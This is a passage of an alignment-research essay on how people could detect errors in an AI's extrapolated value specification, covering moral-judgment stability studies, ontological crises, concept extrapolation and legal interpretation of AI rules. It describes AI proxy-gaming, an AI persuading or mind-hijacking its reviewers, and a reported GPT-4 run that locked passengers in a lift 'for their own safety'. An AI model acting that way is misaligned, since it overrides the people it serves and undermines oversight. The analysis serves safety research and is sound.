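Someone has to judge a procedure's outcome to notice that the outcome is wrong. If the AI recommends something that people firmly believe is monstrous, they can treat the recommendation as evidence that the specification is wrong.

Yudkowsky describes an error that surveys and comparisons between runs could easily miss. Suppose only 20% of people care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky considers this a real possibility under CEV. Every run might produce the same rule, and most people might live contentedly under it, but someone who read it today would call it monstrous.

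### Principles and cases

Philosophers test their theories in much the same way when they seek reflective equilibrium. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of reasoning and particular inferences by fitting them to each other, amending rules that permit inferences they are unwilling to accept and rejecting inferences that break rules they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls brought the idea into moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named the method. He gave weight only to considered judgments, which people make confidently, while calm and informed, with nothing to gain from the answer. In Norman Daniels's wider version, as quoted in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), people may also revise their theoretical reasons for accepting a judgment or a principle.

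When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, people can revise either one. The rule "save as many lives as possible" implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, so most people give up the rule in that form. In other cases, people keep the principle and revise the judgment. A man in 1800 who recoils from interracial marriage, but believes that adults may marry whom they like if they harm nobody, may look for a relevant difference between interracial marriage and other marriages, find none, and decide that his disgust was a mistake.

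An extrapolated value specification is also a principle, namely that an AI should do what people would want under certain conditions. If it conflicts with a considered judgment, at least one of the two has to be revised, and which one depends on how secure each was beforehand. People who judge an AI's recommendations have to choose how much weight to give to existing commitments, as the designers of the reflective-equilibrium simulations did.

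Some people fear that CEV will do something horrible. Yudkowsky replies that their ability to imagine an outcome and think "Yuck" is part of what CEV extrapolates. A working procedure should therefore have already taken that judgment into account. If it still recommends the outcome, it either missed the judgment or predicts that people would abandon it after learning and growing. Missing the judgment would be an error, but a predicted change of mind could be either an error or a moral discovery, and people cannot tell which from their disgust alone.

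### Why a good future would horrify people

Arbital illustrates the difficulty with an example in which ancient Greeks invent a superintelligent AI. If they gave it their own values directly, it would pursue glorious death in combat. If they wrote a CEV procedure instead and looked at its output, they would be horrified to see a future without glorious deaths, and might cancel a much better world than their own. But if they refused on principle to look and the procedure had a hidden fault, the AI might turn the world into paperclips.

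Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800, appalled by the America of 2000, are in the same position as the Greeks who look. Future customs that he suggests might horrify people today include abandoning private property, putting six-year-olds above the age of consent, legalizing rape, and moving everyone's mind into a computer, even against their will.

Even if every good future contains something horrifying, a particular horrifying thing may not belong in one. An American of 1800 who could see the whole twentieth century would have recoiled from both interracial marriage and the Nazi death camps. The comparison with the year 2000 is persuasive because readers already believe that abolishing slavery was an improvement, but nobody has that kind of hindsight about the future. Arbital's page itself includes the caveat that not every change is an improvement. People left alone for a thousand years might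 try to modify their own brains and accidentally end up in a permanent, blissful stupor.

Horror at a specific outcome can therefore be good evidence, provided that the judgment behind it is reliable. Yudkowsky says that if he dared to write down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. Suppose that each right on such a list has a 30% chance of being a mistake, and that a sound specification violates the mistaken rights and no others. If faulty specifications also violate each right 30% of the time, a violation is equally likely whether the specification is sound or faulty, so it is not evidence of a fault. A team that rejected every specification with even one violation would reject about 97% of sound specifications (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). A short list of very safe judgments is much more useful than a long list of plausible ones. With ten judgments that each had a 1% chance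 of being mistaken, the team would reject only about 10% of sound specifications.

### The seven Armstrongs

Armstrong thinks people should trust their horror more than this. He describes a series of increasingly altruistic selves, which begins with a wish to value other people more. The second becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. The third extends his concern to all sentient creatures, and the fourth, unsure where sentience begins, to all living things. The fifth can't find a sharp line between living and non-living things, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. The sixth finds something worthwhile in everything. The seventh sees animals eating one another and destroying valuable rocks, and concludes that he should wipe out all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

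Each change responds to a worry that a thoughtful person might have. But Armstrong does not favor the seventh version's values just because they developed from his own. He is fairly sure that torture could make him accept any values, and he sees no reason to prefer the seventh Armstrong's values to those. Now that he knows where this series of changes leads, he would alter it, though he isn't sure whether to give up altruism, learning, or control over his own motives.

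Readers disagreed about whether the first Armstrong was entitled to do this without hearing the seventh Armstrong's arguments. One compared him to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man correctly sees where the reasoning leads but is wrong to count that against it. This reader thought the first Armstrong should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments. Another reader compared him to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who set out to solve "the problem of growing up".

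Giving the first Armstrong a veto would be safe in one sense, because the AI would refuse to make any change to his values if he would object now to its eventual consequences. But the reader who described this rule recognized that it would also prevent a committed racist from ever receiving the less racist values that better information would give him. As a compromise, this reader suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and his extrapolation. That limit means little without a limit on the size of each step, since a single step could take a person from valuing humans to valuing rocks.

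Another proposal was to simulate an argument between the first and last versions and see whether the first gives in. A critic asked whether hypnosis would count as an argument, since the seventh Armstrong's society might consider it an efficient and ethical way to communicate with lesser minds. The proposer replied that neither side could use methods the other would consider brainwashing if he had all the facts. Another reader pointed out that giving the first Armstrong every fact would amount to giving him the argument itself. Giving him only the morally relevant facts would require an AI that could pick them out, and such an AI would hardly need CEV.

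The first Armstrong can reasonably treat the ending as evidence of a mistake and still read the argument to find it. Similarly, a student whose calculation ends in 2 = 1 knows that it contains a mistake before she finds the faulty line. Moral judgments are rarely as certain as that, but "do not destroy all life for the sake of the rocks" comes close. Readers did find faults in the argument. A vague boundary between living and non-living things doesn't make everything on both sides equally valuable, and a decision to value all worthwhile things is circular. If CEV had produced this sequence, the reasoning at each step would have made even the reader who denied Armstrong a vote virtually certain that something was wrong.

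### How stable moral judgments are

People's answers to hard moral cases can depend on which case they see first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and other people. They then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). There, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was to flip a switch that diverts the boxcar towards a single person. The other was to push a hiker into its path or, for half the participants, to drop a person into its path through a trapdoor.

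Among people who judged the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, 24% rated both the same if they saw the switch first, compared with 45% if they saw the push first. Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else. Professors who specialized in ethics were no steadier. 26% of them rated their two cases the same in one order and 56% in the other, although there were only 99 of these professors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect before answering and made them wait at least 15 seconds. This roughly doubled the time they took, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about the problem before the experiment.

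The average rating of flipping the switch rose from 3.2 (mildly good) to 4.2 (slightly bad) when people judged it second. The rating of pushing the hiker changed only from 5.5 to 5.2, so the judgment about the hiker would be the better one to test an AI against.

The wording of an outcome can matter even more than the order. The same participants chose between a programme certain to save 200 of 800 people and one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saving nobody, or between similar programmes for a nuclear accident. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. If an AI writes the description of the future that people are to judge, it can change their verdict without stating a falsehood. Judges should therefore see several descriptions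 of the same outcome, including some written by people who oppose it.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how stable moral judgments are by giving 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, in the same order and with only the characters' names changed. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.66, and 49% of ratings changed. 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not do it" or the reverse. This reversal rate ranged from 8% for a case about a transplant to 20% for one about gas. 46% of participants never reversed a judgment.

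Good reasons explained few of these changes. In a third round, people who had already changed a judgment were more likely to change it again, which one would not expect if they had thought the matter through. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a case accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Some people may have answered carelessly, but a one-time survey will still record many opinions that people would contradict a week later.

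Asking more than once would help. Suppose everyone has a settled view and accidentally gives the opposite answer with the same small probability each time. A 14% reversal rate then corresponds to a 7.6% chance of a wrong answer each time. If researchers ask three times and take the majority answer, the chance falls to about 1.6%. Repetition helps less with people who have no settled view, but their answers will keep changing, so researchers can leave the judgment off the list.

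Asking people how sure they are is easier than measuring how stable their judgments are, and the answers can help a team choose which judgments to examine, but the team should still measure stability. *On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) reports two studies in which judgments about concrete cases were often stable and people had some awareness of which ones were. But philosophers' supposedly stable opinions shifted as much as anyone's, and in the choice-blindness experiment, people with strong moral opinions were no better at noticing that their answers had been reversed. These results may differ because of the questions asked. Philosophers have argued about the trolley problem for decades, whereas one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of an intuition is that torturing a cat for fun is wrong. Few people would change their minds about the cat because they had been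 asked about another case first.

### Stable judgments that may be wrong

A judgment can be stable and still be mistaken. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it, because most other societies have been. He gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams also argues that our practices could be horribly wrong in many distinct ways. If twenty practices each had an independent 5% chance of being a moral catastrophe, the chance that at least one was would be 64%.

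If Williams is right, a sound specification will probably condemn something that most people now consider harmless. If it agreed with present opinion about everything, we would have reason to suspect that it had merely copied that opinion. But his Roman example damages the test less than it first seems to, because the Romans' great mistakes in that example were in what they permitted. Their firm prohibition of human sacrifice still seems right, and a Roman would have been right to reject any future that included it. Prohibitions can be wrong too, as the ban on interracial marriage was, but a history of failing to recognize wrongs doesn't discredit all firm prohibitions equally.

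The evolutionary origin of our values is another reason to doubt confident moral judgments. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has any justification for it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection is comparable to the pill. It favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would have favoured them whether or not they were correct.

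Some philosophers use this argument against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that our own species matters most. Suppose nearly everyone firmly believes that no human should ever suffer for the benefit of other animals, and an extrapolated humanity rejects this. The violation would look alarming by the usual measures, but the belief's stability and popularity would not show that it is true, because evolution could have produced a preference for one's own kind in every society. Dale and Saad note that debunking arguments could change both what extrapolated people prefer and the moral limits that anyone is justified in placing on the procedure's output.

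Dale and Saad say that these arguments are highly controversial, and a person defending a specification can't use them freely. If evolution discredits *all* our values, it also discredits the values that the procedure starts from and whatever the procedure builds on them. An argument against a single value avoids this problem but may extend to other values. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards our own species as a product of tribalism, and then rejects the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. That would resemble the slide of the seven Armstrongs, and examining each step would help here too.

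### Judgments that cannot all be right

In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, any specification must contradict some firm moral judgments. A reader of Armstrong's post complained that every view on the subject has highly counterintuitive conclusions. Another replied that this is unavoidable, citing a theorem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published in 2000.

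A simpler argument, adapted from Derek Parfit, illustrates such results. Each number in the table is a person's well-being, and any life above zero is worth living.

| World | Population | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, plus another million at 10 | 55.5 |
| B | 2 million people at 60 | 60 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. So B must be better than A, although B has twice as many people and they are all much worse off than the people in A. Repeating the two steps with suitable numbers eventually leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is also better than A. Most people find that conclusion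 unacceptable. To avoid it, they must reject one of the comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive.

The difficulty extends beyond this example. Arrhenius proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every condition on a short list of very plausible ones. If a team includes such a set of judgments in its test, every specification that answers all the questions consistently will violate at least one of them, so the test will flag sound and faulty specifications alike. The team should first look for contradictions among its own judgments and, if it finds any, decide which violations it could tolerate. For example, it might accept a specification that gave up the comparison between A and A+ but not one that preferred the enormous population.

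### Heeding "no" more than "yes"

Yudkowsky proposes giving forecast objections more weight than forecast requests because a request would rule out more of the future. He would require relatively little agreement for CEV to avoid a narrow set of futures, and would let it act on a warning from very distant future selves. Steering humanity *into* a narrow set of futures would require much wider agreement and a more predictable extrapolation. If there were 1,000 possible futures, mistakenly rejecting one would leave 999, some of them probably almost as good, while mistakenly choosing one would rule out all the others.

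Yudkowsky's reasoning about the wishes of extrapolated people also applies to the judgments of people today. An objection to torturing conscious beings for fun excludes few futures that anyone would want, while the Greeks' wish for glorious death in combat would exclude nearly all of them. Phrasing that wish as a prohibition, "no future without glorious deaths", would not change this.

A narrow prohibition can still do terrible harm. The ban on interracial marriage left most of society's future options open, but it stopped couples from marrying. Rejecting abolition would have kept millions of people enslaved. The case for caution is strongest when not acting is tolerable and people can reconsider later.

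Yudkowsky withdrew the asymmetry from CEV's starting rules because it might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He was still willing to let people stop the system before it started irrevocably, writing that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But people can also steer the outcome by rejecting enough alternatives. He would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts, which gives them log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Someone who tried sixteen specifications and kept their favorite would have 4 bits, and the result would reflect their tastes as well as humanity's wishes.

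### Making a list before the run

A team can avoid much of the bias in judging an output by writing down its moral judgments before it runs the procedure. People who have already seen the output may drop their objections because they trust the AI, or find new ones because they dislike the result. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. They might still agree to let an AI settle the question by the ordinary rules of evidence, and they will agree more easily before it has produced an answer. People with different moral views could likewise find it easier to agree on what would count as a failure before they know whose views the output favours.

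The team would then grade each judgment. To measure stability, it could ask the same people several times over a few months, varying the order and wording of the questions. To measure breadth, it should look at the *lowest* support in any group, not just the average. In 1800, average support for slavery could have been high, but support among slaves would have been the lowest of any group. The table gives three invented examples, two of them from Yudkowsky's list of future horrors. As before, it assumes that 10% of specifications are faulty, that faulty ones violate each judgment 30% of the time, and that sound ones do so only when the judgment is mistaken.

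| Judgment | Reversals between surveys | Lowest support in any group | Chance that the judgment is mistaken | Chance that a specification that violates it is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing people for entertainment is wrong | 1% | 98% | 1% | 77% |
| Moving people's minds into computers against their will is wrong | 5% | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| Abolishing private property is wrong | 20% | 35% | 30% | 10% |

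The team has to estimate the fourth column because the surveys do not supply it. It should raise an estimate if a debunking argument applies to the judgment or if the judgment protects the people who hold it. The estimates will be rough, but the order of the rows matters more than the exact figures. A violation of the first judgment would justify stopping to investigate, but a violation of the third would not by itself be evidence of an error.

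The builders must not keep adjusting the procedure just to make it pass. If a specification avoids torture for entertainment only because its builders added a rule against it, the specification may be as faulty as before, and the test will no longer reveal the fault. Separate groups could keep part of the list secret from the builders, so that passing the hidden part would still be some evidence that the procedure is sound. Even then, a procedure that merely copied present opinions would pass every item.

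When the specification violates a judgment, the AI should have to explain what led people from their present view to the opposite one. Suppose the specification recommends moving everyone's mind into a computer by force. If the explanation is that a disease will otherwise kill everyone within a year, doctors can check for the disease. If the explanation is a moral argument, people can read it and look for the kind of mistake that readers found in Armstrong's sequence. If extrapolated people have simply stopped caring about consent, no new fact or argument supports the change, so the team needs to know what made them stop.

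Explanations are also risky because a very capable AI might persuade people of anything. Arbital's page warns that even looking inside a CEV calculation could expose people to material that hijacks their minds. One of Armstrong's readers considered restricting the exchange to written if-then statements with probabilities attached, but wasn't sure that this would prevent brainwashing or that it would change many racists' minds. The team could at least measure how persuadable its reviewers are by asking the AI for an equally polished case for the opposite conclusion and showing it to a separate group. If 60% of reviewers accept the real explanation and 55% accept the opposing one, their acceptance is very weak evidence that the real explanation is right.

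Some explanations may be too hard for anyone alive to understand. If people had to understand every detail of a better future, extrapolation would lose much of its purpose, since the hunter-gatherer Fred could not follow the design of an AI either. Yudkowsky requires less than that. He could imagine handing the world over to a volition he did not understand, as long as he had a reason for doing so that he could understand. The AI could give Fred such a reason by repeatedly making surprising predictions that he could check. That record would support trusting the AI about facts, but much less about whether torture for entertainment is acceptable, because no prediction Fred can check would test that.

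## Failures of interpretation

People can judge a verdict only after the AI has worked out what the specification asks for. An *interpretive anomaly* occurs when the AI cannot work this out, or when it follows the wording to a result nobody can have meant. A term may no longer refer to anything in the AI's picture of the world, two clauses may require opposite things, or a phrase may have several readings that used to agree but no longer do. In Spizzirri's example, "transparency" acquired a second reading once an AI could give clear but false explanations.

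### Terms that lose their referent

An AI pursues a goal by using a model to predict what its actions will do, and the goal may refer to things in that model. If the AI replaces the model with a better one, the goal may stop making sense. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. De Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Nothing it has learned makes that temperature less desirable, but it can no longer calculate how well it is meeting its goal.

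An agent could avoid the crisis by pursuing only a sensory signal, because the set of possible signals stays the same whatever the agent learns. But the signal is only a proxy for what the builders care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. So de Blanc tried to translate goals from the old model to the new one. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

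His method searches for translations that let each model stand in for the other:

*T*<sub>1</sub> ≈ φ<sup>−1</sup> *T*<sub>0</sub> φ.

Here φ translates new positions into old ones, φ<sup>−1</sup> translates old positions into new ones, and *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> are the old and new models' predictions of where a step will take the agent. Reading from right to left, the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The method applies the same test in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict the agent will see. This was the best translation it found:

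| Position in the new corridor | Position in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal still applies because the new model also has a right end. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give full value to the new second position and about half to the middle one, because the old goal doesn't specify whether the middle counts. A designer could treat such partial values as a warning. Another possible warning comes from translating each old position into the new model and back. The two ends come back unchanged, but the old second position comes back as itself only 85% of the time.

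De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Another weakness for detecting errors is that the search always returns some translation, even when no good one exists. In that case, an AI that didn't check the fit would confidently keep pursuing a goal that had lost its meaning.

The term "people" in an extrapolated value specification could become ambiguous. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) involves finding agreement among people, and counting them is easy as long as each mind has one body. If the AI learns to copy minds, one man could become a thousand with identical wishes. The software would probably keep running and count him once or a thousand times, depending on how somebody had written the counting routine years earlier.

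### Conflicting clauses and double meanings

Suppose a man does not want to know whether he has inherited a fatal disease. CEV is based on what he would want if he "knew more", which seems to include knowing the test result. But his wishes must also be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and he wishes to leave the result out. In Yudkowsky's example, the procedure checks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before determining what that volition wants. Checking first whether the man wants a fact included would help here, but the designers would still have to decide whether to consult him as he is now or as he would be after reading the result.

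Sometimes the conflict is in the person's volition rather than in the wording of the specification. Yudkowsky describes a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls Fred's volition on this question muddled. A team can test which kind of conflict it has by changing the order in which the procedure applies its clauses. If this changes the verdict for everyone who would rather not know something, the clauses probably conflict. If it changes only Fred's verdict, the problem is more likely in Fred's volition.

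"Knew more" has several readings even when no other clause interferes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred learns a single fact, the diamond's location. The Arbital version is instead about what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. These readings could lead to different choices for a woman deciding whether to stay married. She might stay if she knew all the ordinary facts about her husband, but leave if she knew every unkind thought he had ever had about her. Both versions of her know more than she does, and whose choice should count as hers depends partly on one's views about privacy and marriage. A designer who picks a reading therefore takes a position on those issues.

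Arbital concedes that terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. It suggests that builders might first have to make an AI that has learned to understand what people mean by their instructions, then give it CEV as an instruction. That would save them from defining every term by hand. But any mistake in what the AI had learned about meaning would be present in every run.

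### Results nobody can have meant

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In a less dramatic example from Arbital, a man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A procedure that needs a consistent ranking will not find one, and taken literally, it might conclude that it can do nothing for him. Nobody who set out to help people could have meant that. The AI could offer him all three at once and see which he picks, or estimate which he would enjoy most. It could work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular, unless the answer varied wildly with how someone explained this to him. Or it could let him choose his own topping and make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned, which he certainly wants.

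Arbital applies a similar test to the whole procedure. It expects extrapolated people to disagree about pizza toppings, which the AI should then leave alone, but to agree that they do not want an AI to destroy them. If the procedure finds no coherent wish even to survive, Arbital calls this suspicious and suggests that the designers may have construed what people want in a silly way. For example, they might have counted a wish as shared only if every person has it. One person in eight billion who wanted everyone dead would then be enough to exclude the wish to survive.

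A report that people have no common wish to live seems a better alarm than horror at a strange future, because it concerns what people want. The ancient Greeks had good evidence about what they wanted but poor evidence about what was right. The report could still be true of some very distant extrapolation, but a misconstrued procedure is much more likely. Arbital also considers what would follow if *every* reasonable construal failed to cohere. People would then need another idea of what it means to help, but that idea should still rule out handing someone orange juice they don't know is poisoned. A team can therefore keep a few such cases as tests even if it throws away the rest of its specification.

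An AI might also be unable to predict human moral judgments at all. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that these judgments depend on some hidden power of carbon atoms that silicon cannot match. In that case, he expects the attempt to fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly", because the procedure will detect that its predictions are wrong. He expects the same if the procedure predicts people well but predicts that they would not want a soulless machine to do so.

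A total failure would be visible if someone compared the predictions with real people's answers before adoption and the system stopped when they did not match. Partial failures are harder to see. If a test has 1,000 questions and only five are about copied minds, a system that gets all five wrong can still score 99.5%. After adoption, stopping may also cause harm, because hospitals and power stations may depend on the AI by then.

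### Keeping several readings open

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the series of increasingly altruistic selves, has worked on getting an AI to notice when a concept breaks down. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* on AXRP, he uses *model splintering* for the breakdown of the concepts on which someone built a goal, and *concept extrapolation* for extending those concepts to the new situation. He puts a change of physics at one end of a scale and a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, at the other. Energy also had one clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature had at least two successors, a quantity in physics (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and how hot or cold people feel.

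Armstrong's main example uses pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad", so an AI can earn reward for the "happy" pictures without distinguishing the expression from the word. Once it gains the ability to change the text, it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark in which an AI has to detect that the two features have separated and propose several candidates for what its reward could have meant. Here, one candidate rewards smiles and the other rewards the word. Someone can then choose between them, whereas an AI that had adopted the word as its target without proposing alternatives would not have alerted anyone.

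The unsmiling face labelled "happy" distinguishes between two interpretations that fit all the earlier data, as do the materials containing both elements in Sevi and Laulainen's study.

An AI cannot keep every possible interpretation, because there are too many. Armstrong shows this with pictures of one handwritten digit above another, where the two digits always match. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could classify the pictures equally well by the upper left curve of the top zero, or by hundreds of other fragments. Which features the AI should distinguish depends on what it sees next. If it sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it will separate the top digit from the bottom digit, but if it sees pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit differ, it will separate the halves. So the method can flag only distinctions that the AI has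 encountered or imagined.

An AI extrapolating human values might keep three readings of what people "want": what they choose, what they say they want, and what leaves them content. These usually agree in ordinary life, but they differ when an AI can make people content with anything. The AI should report that case to someone instead of picking the reading that is easiest to satisfy. Armstrong says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, and he thinks experiments will settle more than proofs.

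He also gives a moral example. The men who declared that all men are created equal did not intend for women to vote, but he sees a fairly straight line from the declaration to the suffragettes and counts it as a successful extrapolation. The men's intentions are therefore an imperfect guide to the right reading, and a system that asked them in 1776 what they meant would have received the wrong answer.

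### Absurd results in court

Courts have long dealt with laws that produce absurd results when read literally. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), prosecutors charged a sheriff with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier for murder. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such an arrest. Under this principle, known as the *absurdity doctrine*, a court can disregard or modify a provision that would otherwise lead to a result no reasonable person could endorse (He, Nadeem et al., *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

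Critics reply that the doctrine lets judges rewrite statutes. A provision that looks odd may be a compromise that was needed to pass the law, and a judge who calls its result absurd may just dislike it. This criticism is even stronger for an extrapolated value specification, which exists partly to overrule what people now find reasonable. An ancient Greek judge could have rejected a future without glorious deaths in combat by arguing that no reasonable person could endorse it.

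A narrower test is whether the result defeats the authors' purpose. Letting a murder suspect go free does not serve a law meant to protect the mail, and tiny smiley faces do not serve people who wanted to be happy. The Greeks could not reject the peaceful future on this ground, because they adopted CEV to find out whether their love of glorious death was a mistake. The critics object to what judges do after finding an absurdity, not to their noticing one, so they have much less reason to worry about a reviewer who can report an absurd result but cannot change the specification.

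He and colleagues describe a similar rule for contradictions. Under the *irreconcilability canon*, if a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions at the same time, neither has any effect. Applying this rule to the man who does not want his test result would be drastic, because it would delete "knew more", on which most of the extrapolation depends. The canon is more useful for identifying conflicts than for resolving them.

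### How language models read rules

He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to control a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had told it about a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. A couple who seemed not to know this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it released them because keeping them longer might do more harm than good. The first law's wording allowed both decisions, but locking the couple in is hard to defend as serving the law's purpose.

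To measure how often this kind of ambiguity matters, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. Zhang and colleagues' judges had similar trouble with OpenAI's Model Spec.

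The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told the models how to read them, using twelve strategies adapted from law, such as reading a rule narrowly, according to its text, or broadly, according to its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 bits when they split four to one, and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions about interpretation. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

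Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement, although He et al. reason that it can only reduce it. If ten strategies split eight to two, a selection of four may split evenly. He et al. also found in their experiments that some strategies did not help reliably.

Another way to reduce disagreement is to write a longer rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared paragraph-length definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with much more detailed ones. The detailed definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and includes decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. Six models labelled 1,200 real conversations per category under each definition. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, four of the models disagreed with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about whether a conversation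 showed an intent to harass.

| Model | Paragraph definition | Detailed definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

Disagreement fell most in the study for GPT-5.4 Mini, by a factor of about 57. Across all categories, disagreement ranged from 2 to 66 per 1,000 under the paragraph definitions, and fell below 3 for the stronger models under the detailed definitions. The smallest model improved less because it often matched harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed them. People also struggled with the long definitions. In a separate set of 392 conversations, three human annotators using the detailed definition of nonviolent crime disagreed in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three leading models.

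More detailed definitions removed most of the disagreement among three leading models, but 191 disagreements remained. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that most were ambiguous, with the models citing different but real provisions. Much of the remaining disagreement came from conflicting clauses, such as a rule about slurs and an exclusion for educational material. A human could settle the ambiguous cases only by bringing in an outside view of how suspicious to be of the user.

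Readers can also apply a wrong definition consistently. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same conversations under different definitions of nonviolent crime, the labels differed in 209 to 587 cases per 1,000. The choice of definition therefore mattered far more than the choice of strong model. If a team wrote 300 lines on what "knew more" means, its runs would probably agree much better. But each line would involve a decision about what counts as an improvement in someone's knowledge, and agreement between runs would not show that the team had decided well.

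### When instructions run out

OpenAI moved towards general principles when it reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of its detailed style guidance. It also updated the chain of command, used to decide which instructions apply when they conflict, and added advice on using earlier conversations and other context to interpret what someone means.

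*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that criticizes both models that follow instructions only literally and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. An extrapolated value specification has the AI act on such predictions. OpenAI's approach works because the user is there to clarify what his instructions leave open, whereas nobody can ask the version of him who has had fifty more years to grow up.

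General values probably make anomalies harder to detect. When a model has only specific rules, a case that none of them covers is easy to recognize. A value such as "care" applies to almost anything, so the model can reach a decision without anyone learning that no specific instruction covered the case. Developers could still find these cases by having the model record when it relied on its own judgment and which value it put first. If two copies of the model put different values first in the same case, the specification doesn't settle which value should take priority there.

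Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples do not teach a reader what to do in hard cases, since several considerations already support the same answer. Such examples are also poor tests, because a model that has misunderstood the text will still get them right. In a useful example, two plausible readings give different answers, as with the unsmiling face labelled "happy".

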